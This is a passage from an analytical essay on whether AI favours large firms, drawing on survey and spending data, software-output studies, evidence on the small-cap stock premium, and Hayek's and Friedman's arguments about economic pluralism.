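Firms with at least 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to use AI as firms with fewer than 20. Below 50 employees, size made little difference. The smallest firms were slightly more likely to use AI than those with 5 to 19 employees, but the gap is small enough to be chance. However, *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a study of the same survey from 2023 and 2024, which also found that AI use didn't rise steadily with size and was higher among young firms.

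AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May, fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with 250 or more. AI use in both groups seems to have risen by a few percentage points since then.

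Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the share of firms using AI jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question. Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts may not think of that as superintelligence. The figures in the table predate the second change.

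The size gap looks wider in Europe. In Ireland, 57.7% of large firms used AI in 2025, against 28.6% of medium-sized firms and 17.2% of small ones, according to the Central Statistics Office. The Irish survey counts any use of AI, from chatbots to autonomous robots, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones. Across the EU, one in five firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*.

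Large firms are ahead of small ones in using AI, and *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that differences between sectors didn't explain the gap in 15 rich countries. Small firms also lag behind in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses spending records from Ramp, a company that handles other businesses' payments. But in those records, AI use varies much more by industry than by firm size.

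A gap like this is also normal for business software. In 2025, 69% of large EU firms used software for analysing business data, compared with 11% of small ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. That ratio is more than six to one, while the Irish ratio for AI is a little over three to one, so AI may be spreading to small firms more easily than some older tools did.

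### What a "yes" leaves out

A large firm has more workers than a small one, so it is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. Suppose 1% of all workers use AI, whatever the size of their employer. A firm with three workers then has a 3% chance of having at least one AI user, and a firm with 300 has a 95% chance. Surveys of firms can therefore show a huge gap in AI use between large and small firms even if their workers are equally likely to use it.

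*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. But 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, so far above the Census Bureau's figure that the choice of firms and questions must matter a lot. Executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

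The Census Bureau also got a similar result. Over the previous six months, 2.3% of American firms reported that AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes. With so few large or small firms reporting an effect, AI can hardly have made large employers grow relative to small ones yet.

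That could change as companies learn how to use AI. The Census Bureau's researchers found that firms using AI in more functions were doing better commercially and were also more likely to report cutting staff because of it. Successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, so this doesn't show that AI caused their success. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use at work, warns that differences between firms could widen if larger ones adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better, even when everyone can buy the same models.

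### AI investment before ChatGPT

Large firms gained more from the previous generation of AI. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used employees' CVs to measure how much companies invested in AI in the 2010s. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they brought out new products. Columbia Business School's description of an earlier version of the paper put the gain in sales at up to 14.6%. Most of the growth went to firms that were already large, and industries with more of this growth became more concentrated.

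A fast-growing company hires more staff of all kinds, including AI specialists. To check whether growth was driving the AI hiring, the researchers used the fact that some companies were better placed than others to recruit from universities that produced many AI graduates, and their results still held.

Findings from the 2010s may be a poor guide to the present. Back then, a company that wanted its own AI usually needed specialists to build it and a lot of data to train it on. Today a company with five employees can rent one of the best models in the world for a monthly fee. The advantage of size may therefore have moved from using AI to building it.

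The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports no significant increase in market power among firms that used older, non-generative AI. But sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and markups grew faster where there was more AI patenting, especially in the technology sector. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that researchers can reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure companies inventing AI, developing it in-house or buying it.

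All of these studies bear on who is growing, and none of them measures vertical integration.

### Many new businesses, few new employers

Small firms look stronger in the figures on new businesses. From January 2025 to October 2026, Americans filed an average of 495,666 applications a month, about 70% more than in 2018 and 2019, according to Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*. An application is only a request for a tax number, and plenty of applicants never sell anything. The Census Bureau therefore also projects how many applications will lead to a business with a payroll within a year:

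| Month | Applications | Projected new employers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 535,041 | 31,434 | 5.9% |
| September 2026 | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

The first two rows come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) and its release for September 2026. Those two months had almost the same number of applications, but the second had nearly 8% fewer projected employers. The average share since 2005 is 10.2%, according to the comparison site Finder.

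Duprey thinks AI is the most likely reason for the boom in one-person companies, because it can draft the website, adverts and accounts that a founder once had to pay for. But much of the boom came before ChatGPT, and the pandemic had already set off a surge. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports an estimate by the trading firm Citadel Securities that business applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT's launch. If they are now 70% above their 2018 and 2019 level, they must already have been more than a third above it when ChatGPT came out.

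AI exposure seems to be related to growth in business applications since late 2022. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared 19 sectors using a score for how much of each sector's work AI could affect. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications rose 46% in professional services, which are highly exposed, and 7% in construction, which isn't. The relationship was weak in 2023, weakened further, and then strengthened steadily from the spring of 2024, as AI models were improving.

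Finance is an exception, since it is the most exposed sector but applications there rose by only 7%. When Gallacher divided the economy into 83 smaller sectors, the relationship held only when the bigger sectors counted for more. The exposed sectors also tend to be ones where people can work from home, so the spread of remote work could explain part of the pattern.

Applications from people who planned to pay wages fell over the same period. They fell less in more exposed sectors, but Gallacher's fitted line still implies a drop of about 9% from before ChatGPT for a sector as exposed as professional services. AI seems to be encouraging people to start businesses without encouraging them to hire employees.

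Evidence from China also suggests that AI use favours small firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined every firm registered there between 2021 and 2024 and found that generative AI mainly encouraged small firms to enter the market. The effect was largest in places with many people skilled in AI. The study suggests that these new firms could reduce concentration, but they would do so only if they took customers from large firms.

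Most one-person businesses sell very little. American businesses without employees average less than $60,000 a year in sales, so the country could gain millions more of them without much production moving away from large firms.

The application figures also count new businesses the same way regardless of who their customers are. A designer who leaves an advertising agency and sells the same work back to it has moved a task from inside a firm to the market, but someone who starts selling candles online has not.

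### More code, but not many more products

Starting a business or a piece of software is easier than finishing one that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the difference using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. By 2026 the tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. Using all of them together had these effects:

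| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions of software | 30% |

The number of lines of code rose about seventeenfold, so the effect shrank at every step towards a finished product. The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code and get it ready for release. They estimated that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both start out equally important (an assumption made here to keep the numbers simple), one stage of production looks like this:

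output = (½ × *A*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

*A* is the work AI supplies and *H* is human effort. When both are 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI's work raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited amount raises it to only 1.26. Doubling both raises output to 2. On this account, better AI helps much more once it can also do the reviewing.

Finished software then needs users. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and more of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are bad, or people need more time to discover them. Similarly, according to a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel that Demirer and colleagues cite, language models tripled the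 number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

A solo developer can now write far more code than before, but a company with millions of customers can more easily get a new product noticed. That has probably limited how much business small firms have taken from large ones so far.

These data leave out software that companies write only for their own use. If a company used AI to write its own replacement for a program it once bought, neither GitHub's public records nor the app stores would show the switch.

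### What companies have stopped buying

Spending records show the firm boundary more directly. Slashdot's *New Study Tracks How Businesses Quietly Replaced Freelancers With AI Tools* reports that Ryan Stevens, an applied scientist at Ramp, tracked spending by thousands of the company's customers. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share spent on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share spent on AI model providers rose from zero to 2.85%.

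For a company that spends $10 million a year, that would mean paying $52,000 less to freelancers and $285,000 more to AI companies. If an employee now makes a logo with AI instead of commissioning one, the company has brought the logo in-house. But its purchases from outsiders have gone up, because it has to buy the AI. So the same change counts as more vertical integration when measured by tasks and less when measured by spending. The money has also moved from many individual sellers to a few large companies.

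Ramp's customers aren't a representative sample of American businesses. Online freelancing was also unusually popular during the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Freelance marketplaces were a tiny part of these companies' spending even before the fall, and the study doesn't show whether companies have brought larger purchases, such as legal work or accounting, in-house.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that clients who still hire freelancers now often buy several capabilities together to get a finished result, such as AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics. One freelancer may then do work that the client used to divide among several people and coordinate itself. In that case, some of the coordination has moved out of the client's firm, the opposite of what happened with the logo.

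### Who sells the AI

Businesses have many more AI models to choose from than they did two years ago. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, while prices fell.

Customers aren't spread evenly among AI providers. In the Ramp data, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in number of paying businesses, and xAI, the third company tracked, is far behind both. These figures exclude Google's free tools and AI built into other software.

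Some AI developers have also begun competing with their customers. Cursor, a popular coding tool, was built on models from companies such as Anthropic, which now sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 225.8 million pieces of public work on GitHub that carried a coding agent's name. Claude Code produced 83% of them, and the top three agents, which include Cursor, produced 94%. The exact shares mean little because the figures count different units for different agents and exclude private work, but Claude Code's lead is very large.

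An AI developer that sells a finished coding tool as well as the model inside it is vertically integrating, which brings more stages of production inside one firm. It might do the same in law or accounting. *Competition in the age of AI* reports that large incumbents frequently buy start-ups that build on AI, so these start-ups may also end up inside larger companies.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of models. Most advanced AI runs on Nvidia chips, which many businesses rent through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A wide choice of models doesn't help a small firm much if they all run on the same scarce hardware and its price goes up.

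### Models that anyone can download

The spread of open-weight models, which companies can download, modify and run themselves, is the main force working against the leading developers. The best ones come from China and are some months behind the strongest American models. Anyone can run them, so many hosting companies can offer the same model and compete on price. A developer also can't cut off a customer who already has a copy.

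In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and recommend keeping the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

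Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, none of which is a small business. Open models may help large companies more, because running one well takes engineers, and a company that uses AI heavily can spread their salaries over more work. If two engineers cost $500,000 a year and an open model saves 80% of the bill for a rented one, switching saves money only if that bill is more than $625,000 a year. A small firm would do better to use a hosting company, which spreads the cost of engineers over many customers.

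Open models also let Cursor depend less on Anthropic, a supplier that has become a competitor. Anthropic can raise its prices, but it can't charge Cursor a premium much larger than the extra quality is worth while a cheap open model is nearly as good. Cursor would have less bargaining power if the quality gap grew, or if the government restricted Chinese models before American open models caught up.

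## Does the fading small-cap premium show that big firms have become better?

Some people in online debates about AI argue that the stock market has already shown that technology favours large firms. They start from the small-cap premium, the extra average return that shares of small companies have been said to earn over shares of large ones. Small companies' shares have earned no such premium for years. They conclude that IT has made size an advantage, since it lets a company like Amazon direct more than a million workers, and they expect AI to increase that advantage greatly.

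Share returns are a poor test of whether big firms have become better, because they depend on how companies do compared with what investors expected. A very well-run company can earn ordinary returns if investors already expected it to do well.

### Good companies cost more

A share is worth what it will pay its owner in future. If the payout grows at a steady rate, a standard formula gives the price:

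price = next year's payout / (required return − expected growth)

The required return is the yearly gain investors demand to hold the share. It is higher for shares that are riskier or harder to sell. With a payout of 5, growth of 3% and a required return of 8%, the share is worth 100. Its owner earns 8% a year, 5% from the payout and 3% from growth.

Suppose the company then installs a better computer system, and investors raise their growth forecast to 4%. The price jumps to 125, so anyone who already owned the share gains 25%. But someone who buys it the next day earns 4% from the payout and 4% from growth, which is 8% again.

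| | Payout | Expected growth | Required return | Price | Yearly return from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | 5 | 3% | 8% | 100 | 8% |
| Its prospects improve | 5 | 4% | 8% | 125 | 8% |
| Its shares become easier to sell | 5 | 3% | 7% | 125 | 7% |
| A company that everyone knows is excellent | 5 | 6% | 8% | 250 | 8% |

The excellent company costs two and a half times as much as the original one, and its buyers earn the same return. When the shares become easier to sell, the price also rises by 25%, although the business hasn't changed.

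Large firms could therefore be far more productive than small ones without their shares earning higher returns. Their shares would earn higher returns only while the firms kept beating expectations or investors kept changing the returns they required.

### How economists measure the premium

"Small" here refers to market capitalisation, a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. *The Relationship Between Return and Market Value of Common Stocks* (Banz, 1981) found that shares in smaller companies on the New York Stock Exchange had returned more than shares in larger ones for at least forty years, even after allowing for risk. Most of the effect came from very small companies, and returns differed little between average-sized and large ones.

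This was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of share prices, which held that a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market. Fama and French (1992), in *Cross section of expected stock returns*, called Banz's result the most prominent contradiction of the theory. They later built the usual measure of the premium, SMB ("small minus big"). Dartmouth's *Description of Fama/French Factors* gives monthly figures for it back to July 1926.

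To calculate SMB, researchers divide companies into small and big, then divide each half into three groups by how cheap the shares are relative to book value. They subtract the average return of the three big groups from that of the three small ones. If the small groups return 1.4%, 1.0% and 0.6% in a month and the big groups return 1.2%, 0.8% and 0.4%, SMB is 0.2%. Researchers group shares by cheapness because cheap shares have tended to earn more, whatever the company's size, and this could otherwise distort the comparison between small and big companies.

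Market capitalisation is a doubtful measure of an organisation's size. Suppose two companies have the same staff and sales, and investors expect each to pay out 5 a year with no growth. If investors require a return of 8% from the safer company and 10% from the riskier one, their shares are worth 62.50 and 50. The riskier company counts as smaller and gives investors a higher return, so a small-cap premium appears even though the organisations are the same size. The economist Jonathan Berk raised this objection in the 1990s. He found no significant premium when he measured size without share prices, according to Asness, Frazzini and colleagues (2018), in *Size Matters, if You Control Your Junk*.

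### The premium by decade

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, give the American size premium for each decade:

| Decade | Small companies' extra return, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1920s | −12.4 |
| 1930s | 3.9 |
| 1940s | 5.1 |
| 1950s | −0.1 |
| 1960s | 3.2 |
| 1970s | 5.3 |
| 1980s | 0.2 |
| 1990s | −3.5 |
| 2000s | 10.8 |
| 2010s | −0.1 |
| 2020s, to the end of 2025 | −0.2 |
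| All years | 1.9 |

The premium disappeared in the 1980s, about forty years before ChatGPT, so modern AI can't have caused its disappearance. *A Spline Analysis of the Small Firm Effect* found that average returns from 1980 to 1994 were roughly the same for companies of every size. AI hasn't visibly sped up the decline either, since the 2020s figure is almost identical to the 2010s figure.

Earlier computing doesn't fit the dates much better. Computing seems to have made American firms smaller in the 1980s, when the premium vanished, and larger from 2004 to 2013, yet small companies' shares had their best decade on record in the 2000s. This was partly because large technology companies' shares had become extremely expensive by 2000 and then collapsed. The collapse is a good example of returns following expectations, since the companies' technology hadn't got worse.

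### Was there ever much of a premium?

The decade figures are also very noisy. Asness and colleagues report that SMB averaged 0.23% a month from 1926 to 2012, with a standard deviation of 3.26%. Researchers usually want an average to be about two standard errors from zero before they trust it. For a premium of this size, that takes

(2 × 3.26 / 0.23)² ≈ 800 months,

or 67 years. Over a single decade, luck alone could easily move the average by 7 percentage points a year in either direction. A decade or two without a premium is therefore weak evidence that it has gone, and a decade or two with one is weak evidence that it existed.

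Banz's original result came partly from a data error. When a company did badly and left the stock exchange, the records often omitted its shareholders' final losses. Suppose 99 small companies gain 10% and another goes bust. The true average return is 8.9%, but it looks like 10% if the failure is missing. Small companies leave the exchange more often, so the error inflated their measured returns more. With corrected data for the years Banz studied, SMB is only 0.16% a month, too little to distinguish from zero.

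The remaining premium comes mostly in January. Between 1926 and 2012, SMB (the return on small stocks minus the return on big ones) averaged 2.30% in January and 0.04% in the other months. If small companies were riskier or better run, it is hard to see why their stocks would earn higher returns mainly in January.

*The Disappearance of the Small Stock Premium* found a strongly positive small-cap premium only from 1975 to 1983, and suggests that investors had sold small companies' shares too cheaply in the crash just before. The premium was also positive in the 2000s. But if the late 1970s were a rebound from a crash, the premium's later fading was mostly a return to normal, which can be explained without computers.

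### Small companies and junk

Asness and colleagues, who all had ties to the investment firm AQR, think the premium is real but hidden by differences in quality. Small companies tend to be what they call junk, meaning unprofitable, unstable or risky, while large companies tend to be high-quality. High-quality shares have earned more than junk. Betting on small companies against large ones therefore also means betting on junk against quality, and the loss from the second bet roughly cancels the gain from the first.

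To separate them, the researchers estimated how much of SMB's return was left after allowing for its exposure to quality. Both columns below are adjusted for market movements, cheapness and recent price trends.

| Period | Premium per month | Premium per month, also allowing for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1979 | 0.25% | 0.57% |
| 1980–1999 | −0.11% | 0.50% |
| 2000–2012 | 0.54% | 0.89% |

On these figures, the premium hardly faded in the 1980s and 1990s. Small companies still earned more than large companies of the same quality.

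Blitz and Hanauer (2022), of the rival investment firm Robeco, confirmed the American result in *Settling the Size Matter* but doubted that it means much. They found even weak signs of the same premium in only three of 23 other countries. When they built American portfolios that balanced quality in advance, the premium was too small to distinguish from zero. It appeared only for investors who also bet against junk shares. The premium is therefore a weak basis for any theory about firms, since it appears clearly only in the United States and ordinary investors can't collect it.

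The finding that large companies are of higher quality does little to support the argument about IT, because allowing for quality raised the small-cap premium by about a third of a percentage point a month even in 1957–1979, when few companies had computers, and by about the same amount in 2000–2012. More recent figures support the argument better. Morningstar's *Why Don't Small-Cap Stocks Reward Investors for Risk?* finds that the quality gap between its small and large American companies, measured by profitability and debt, has widened since 2003. Small companies improved, but large ones improved more, and lately a few giants with exceptional profits account for much of the difference.

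### Did large companies surprise investors?

Hou and van Dijk (2019) provide the most useful evidence for the argument in *Resurrecting the Size Effect*. They attribute the premium's disappearance after the early 1980s to profits that were better than expected at big firms and worse than expected at small ones. Once they removed the effect of these surprises on share prices, small firms still had higher expected returns. We would expect this pattern if big firms had kept improving in ways that investors didn't foresee.

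The size of the surprise depends on what investors had expected. According to Morningstar, small American companies lagged large ones by 0.38 percentage points a year from January 1992 to March 2026. If shares returned about 10% a year, an investor in large companies ended up with about an eighth more money than an investor in small ones. If investors had expected the same return from both, a single modest increase in large companies' expected growth would explain the whole gap. In the pricing example, an increase from 3% to about 3.6% is enough.

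If investors had instead expected small companies to earn 2 percentage points a year more than large ones, then large companies left their investors with about twice as much as expected, relative to small ones. The argument therefore works only if the original premium was real. Its supporters usually take this for granted, but it is the part the data support least.

Even then, higher profits needn't mean better organisation. Large firms may have gained from cheaper foreign labour, lower taxes or weaker competition. Newly listed small firms may also have been worse than those that listed earlier. And a large company can become more profitable either by directing more work itself or by buying more from suppliers.

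### Trading costs, index funds and private companies

Cheaper trading could have reduced the premium without any change in companies. Asness and colleagues found that small companies' shares cost more to trade, and that SMB moves closely with the returns on shares that are hard to sell. Suppose buying and selling a share costs 4% of its price. An investor who holds it for two years needs about 2 percentage points of extra return a year to cover that cost. If the cost falls to 1%, she needs only half a point. Computers did a lot to make trading cheaper, so IT may have shrunk the premium by improving stock exchanges rather than large firms.

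The publication of Banz's work may have had a similar effect. Many funds specialising in small companies opened afterwards. If their purchases pushed up share prices, later buyers would have earned lower returns.

Another explanation is index funds, which hold every share in an index in proportion to its market value. *How Indexing Is Driving the Erosion of the Small-Cap Premium* (Toby, 2025) reports that the strategist Joachim Klement thinks these funds have probably ended the premium permanently. Professional investors can't stray far from an index, so they have to hold the largest companies. Klement argues that each extra dollar invested then raises large companies' prices by more than small ones'. A study he cites estimates that, without index funds, shares that belong to many indices would not have outperformed.

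But index funds were tiny in the early 1980s, so they can't explain why the premium vanished then. Klement's study also begins in 2000, at the start of small companies' best decade. Buying by large institutions such as pension funds is a related explanation that fits the earlier dates better. Paul Gompers and Andrew Metrick found that these institutions kept buying more shares in big companies during the 1980s and 1990s, which raised big companies' share prices relative to those of small companies.

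More recently, many of the best young companies have stayed private. Morningstar's index of private American companies worth over $1 billion grew from 49 members in 2014 to 807 in March 2026. If a start-up grows from $1 billion to $50 billion before going public, investors in small public companies miss all of that growth, and SMB doesn't include it. Private investors also take promising public companies private. In 2025 they bought 39, with a median value of $1.89 billion.

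The small companies that are still listed seem to be weaker. Companies growing out of Morningstar's small-company index outnumbered those falling into it from above in only one of the past seven years, compared with 13 of the 20 years before that. Returns on listed small companies may therefore look poor partly because some of the most successful small companies aren't listed.

The shortage of new listings can't fully explain why small companies have lagged either. Australia has also had few new listings, but its smaller industrial companies gained 49.7% in the two years after October 2023, while large companies gained 38.6% (Preston, 2025, *Is the small cap premium dead?*). In a panel discussion Preston reports, Richard Weiss of the fund manager American Century argued that American small companies lagged partly because their indices contain more financial firms and fewer technology firms.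 He expected the lag to end eventually, as earlier ones had.

### A few enormous companies

At the end of 2025 the American stock market was more concentrated than at any time in at least 100 years, according to Dimson and colleagues. By March 2026 Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up 17.33% of Morningstar's index of large American companies.

Concentration of market value differs from concentration of sales, because a company's market value depends on profits that investors expect many years ahead. In the pricing example, the company's value rose by a quarter before it sold anything extra.

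Much of the recent rise reflects hopes for AI. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* cites a group of 48 large companies that benefit from spending on AI and whose shares have beaten the market by 174 percentage points since the start of 2024. Most of them sell chips, electrical equipment, power and other things data centres need. Investors who pay more for these companies are betting that customers will buy a lot of AI, but those customers could be giant centrally planned firms or millions of small ones.

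The bet on AI may also fail. Five technology companies are spending about $760 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Cambridge Associates estimates that annual depreciation on such assets could reach about $400 billion by 2030, roughly as much as the five companies earned in 2025. If AI brings in less than investors hope, concentration could fall quickly without these companies becoming any worse at managing themselves.

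### The rally of 2026

Small companies lagged again in 2025. The Russell 2000, the best-known index of small American companies, returned 12.8%, compared with 17.4% for large companies and 19.9% for the 50 largest, according to Franklin Resources' *When will US small caps reach the summit*. But the very smallest listed companies returned 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that being larger is a consistent advantage.

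In 2026 small-company stocks outperformed large-company stocks. *מאיפה תגיע האלפא?* (חביב ולדהורן, 2026) reports that the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, was up about 20% for the year by early July, and that analysts credited the AI race and strong profits at small companies. Figures in The Bull's *Russell 2000 Surrenders Outperformance To The Nasdaq* (2026) imply that the index was up about 22% at its peak on 14 August, when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, was up between 13% and 14%.

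The lead had disappeared by 1 October, when both indices were up about 11.5%. The Bull mainly blames rising interest rates, because about 32% of the debt of Russell 2000 companies has a floating rate, compared with about 6% for the S&P 500. If rates rise by 2 percentage points, a typical small company with $100 million of debt soon pays $640,000 more a year, while a typical large company with the same debt pays an extra $120,000.

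By 30 November the Russell 2000's gain for the year had slipped to about 10%. *The Russell 2000 Is Splitting in Two* (Tiarsmith, 2026) quotes a 25 November headline that small companies were nearing their "first win since 2016", so large companies had apparently fallen further in an autumn correction. In early November, profitable companies in the Russell 2000 were up more than 20% for the year, while unprofitable ones were up only 2% or 3%. In 2025 the unprofitable ones had done better.

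Small companies' stock returns had overtaken large companies' by August 2026, lost their lead by October and were regaining it in November. Interest rates and changing hopes for AI are much more plausible causes of these swings than changes in how well the firms were run. The same applies to the longer record, so the faded premium should count for very little in a forecast about giant firms. Hou and van Dijk's profit surprises deserve somewhat more weight because they suggest that large listed companies did better than investors expected, but they don't show that computing was the reason.

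## Would giant planners weaken the checks that markets and pluralism provide?

Investors judge a giant firm by its profits, but its workers, suppliers and customers also care about what they could do if it treated them badly. In an economy with many owners, they can usually deal with someone else. Different owners also try different things, so one mistake doesn't ruin everyone, and they back different politicians. Rulers also face a check because they need millions of people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. AI could weaken all of these checks, though some have little to do with the size of firms.

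### Somewhere else to go

Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that dispersed ownership protects even people who own nothing. If one seller refuses to serve us, we can turn to another, and a worker who can't bear her job can usually leave it, though sometimes only with a large sacrifice. A poor member of a small religious minority is freer if other members own businesses and can hire her than if the state owns everything and gives her a nominal share.

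A planner could control people's lives without rationing goods. Hayek argued that whoever controls production decides what is available and on what terms, even if consumers spend their money as they please. This power would be new, because none of the previous owners had it.

Hayek also expected planners to sort people into a few standard categories to keep their task manageable. Someone who wanted irregular hours, or who would accept low pay for a chance at a job she seemed unsuited to, would lose out. AI weakens this objection because an AI planner could offer each person a different arrangement. But a planner that knew people well enough to do this could also punish them individually, and they would still have no other employer.

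In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the American economist Milton Friedman applied the argument to political dissent. Dissenters have to earn a living, raise money, buy paper and rent halls. Under socialism, they would depend on the government they opposed for all of this. In a market, they only need to persuade a few rich patrons, or a publisher who expects the book to sell.

Friedman's best-known example is the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the film industry refused to hire about 150 writers it suspected of communism. By 1959, blacklisted writers were reportedly writing at least 15% of Hollywood's films, often under false names, because producers wanted good scripts. Friedman concluded that the profit motive had protected these writers. But private companies also ran the blacklist, and it lasted more than a decade.

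AI could make such a blacklist easier to enforce. If one company made most films, its software might recognise a banned writer's style under any name. AI could also let the writer make a film without a studio, but she would still need an AI provider and a distributor willing to serve her. The number of companies offering those services might then matter more to her than the number of studios.

### Independent experiments

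Friedman accepted that a central government could quickly raise standards in areas such as housing or schools by making everyone adopt the best current practice. He objected that this would end the experiments that lead to better practices.

Variety also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose 20 equally large food companies each choose a preservative, and each choice has an independent 5% chance of being harmful. The table compares them with a planner that chooses one preservative for everyone, with the same 5% risk.

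| | Twenty independent choices | One planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of food affected | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that no food is affected | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that all food is affected | Almost zero | 5% |

The average harm is the same, and the planner is more likely to avoid harm altogether. But when one of the 20 companies makes a mistake, the other 19 can still feed people, and comparing customers' health across companies makes the problem easier to find.

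If AI cut the planner's risk to 1%, the average harm would fall by four-fifths. The planner would then be the better choice if the harm were reversible, but perhaps not if people couldn't recover from a mistake that affected everyone. If all 20 companies relied on one AI model, their choices would no longer be independent.

### Economic power and political power

Friedman thought economic power was easier to disperse than political power. A country can have many millionaires, and a new one needn't make the others poorer, but it can have only one central government. He argued that concentration is almost inevitable if the same people hold both kinds of power, and that keeping them in separate hands lets each limit the other.

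Friedman considered capitalism necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, since Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia had mostly private businesses. He also cited Britain's Labour government, which gave itself the power to direct workers into particular jobs after the Second World War, but rarely used it and soon gave it up. Friedman took this to show that planning conflicts with freedom, but it also shows that a democracy can plan a good deal and retreat when planning goes too far. Hayek's warning applies most strongly where voters and courts can't force a retreat.

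Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to centralise production, describe three ways this could also concentrate political power. Larger firms have more money and more reason to lobby. Companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select the news can influence what the public discusses. And if AI makes education less profitable, people may learn fewer of the skills that democracy relies on. They present the last as an open question, and think the political effects depend less on centralisation than on how accountable the powerful are.

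Friedman wrote that Winston Churchill couldn't warn Britons about Hitler over the radio in the years before the war, because the BBC had a monopoly and found him too controversial. This is a little exaggerated, since Churchill did broadcast a talk on the causes of war in 1934. He could also write for newspapers, which had several owners. In Project Syndicate, Acemoglu worries that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same AI model. Readers might never notice what an AI summary had left out, whereas Churchill knew when the BBC turned him down.

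### Why the largest haven't already won

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asks in *Balance of power* (December 2025) why the largest companies and governments haven't already pulled away from everyone else. A company with twice the resources of its rival can often make more than twice the progress. If it grows by 8% a year and the rival by 6%, it will go from twice the rival's size to three and a half times in 30 years.

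In Buterin's account, two forces have prevented this. One is internal coordination costs, which make large organisations hard to run. The other is diffusion, the spread of knowledge as employees take what they know to new jobs and competitors study and copy successful products. If diffusion let the smaller company in the example grow by 8% too, the gap would never widen.

Buterin thinks technology is weakening both forces. Automation lets fewer people run a larger organisation, which makes coordination easier. Knowledge may still spread faster than ever, but control doesn't, because proprietary software and online services let customers use products they can't inspect or change.

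The first half of this argument is less certain than the second, because AI-run firms would still have coordination problems, such as copies of a model that share blind spots. But a company that keeps its best model on its own servers clearly gives competitors less to study than a carmaker whose cars anyone can buy and take apart.

### Does money buy policy?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the study people cite most often for the influence of wealth on American policy. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the wishes of middle-income people, people near the top tenth of incomes, and major interest groups.

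When all three groups were accounted for together, middle-income people had almost no measurable influence. A policy change happened about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

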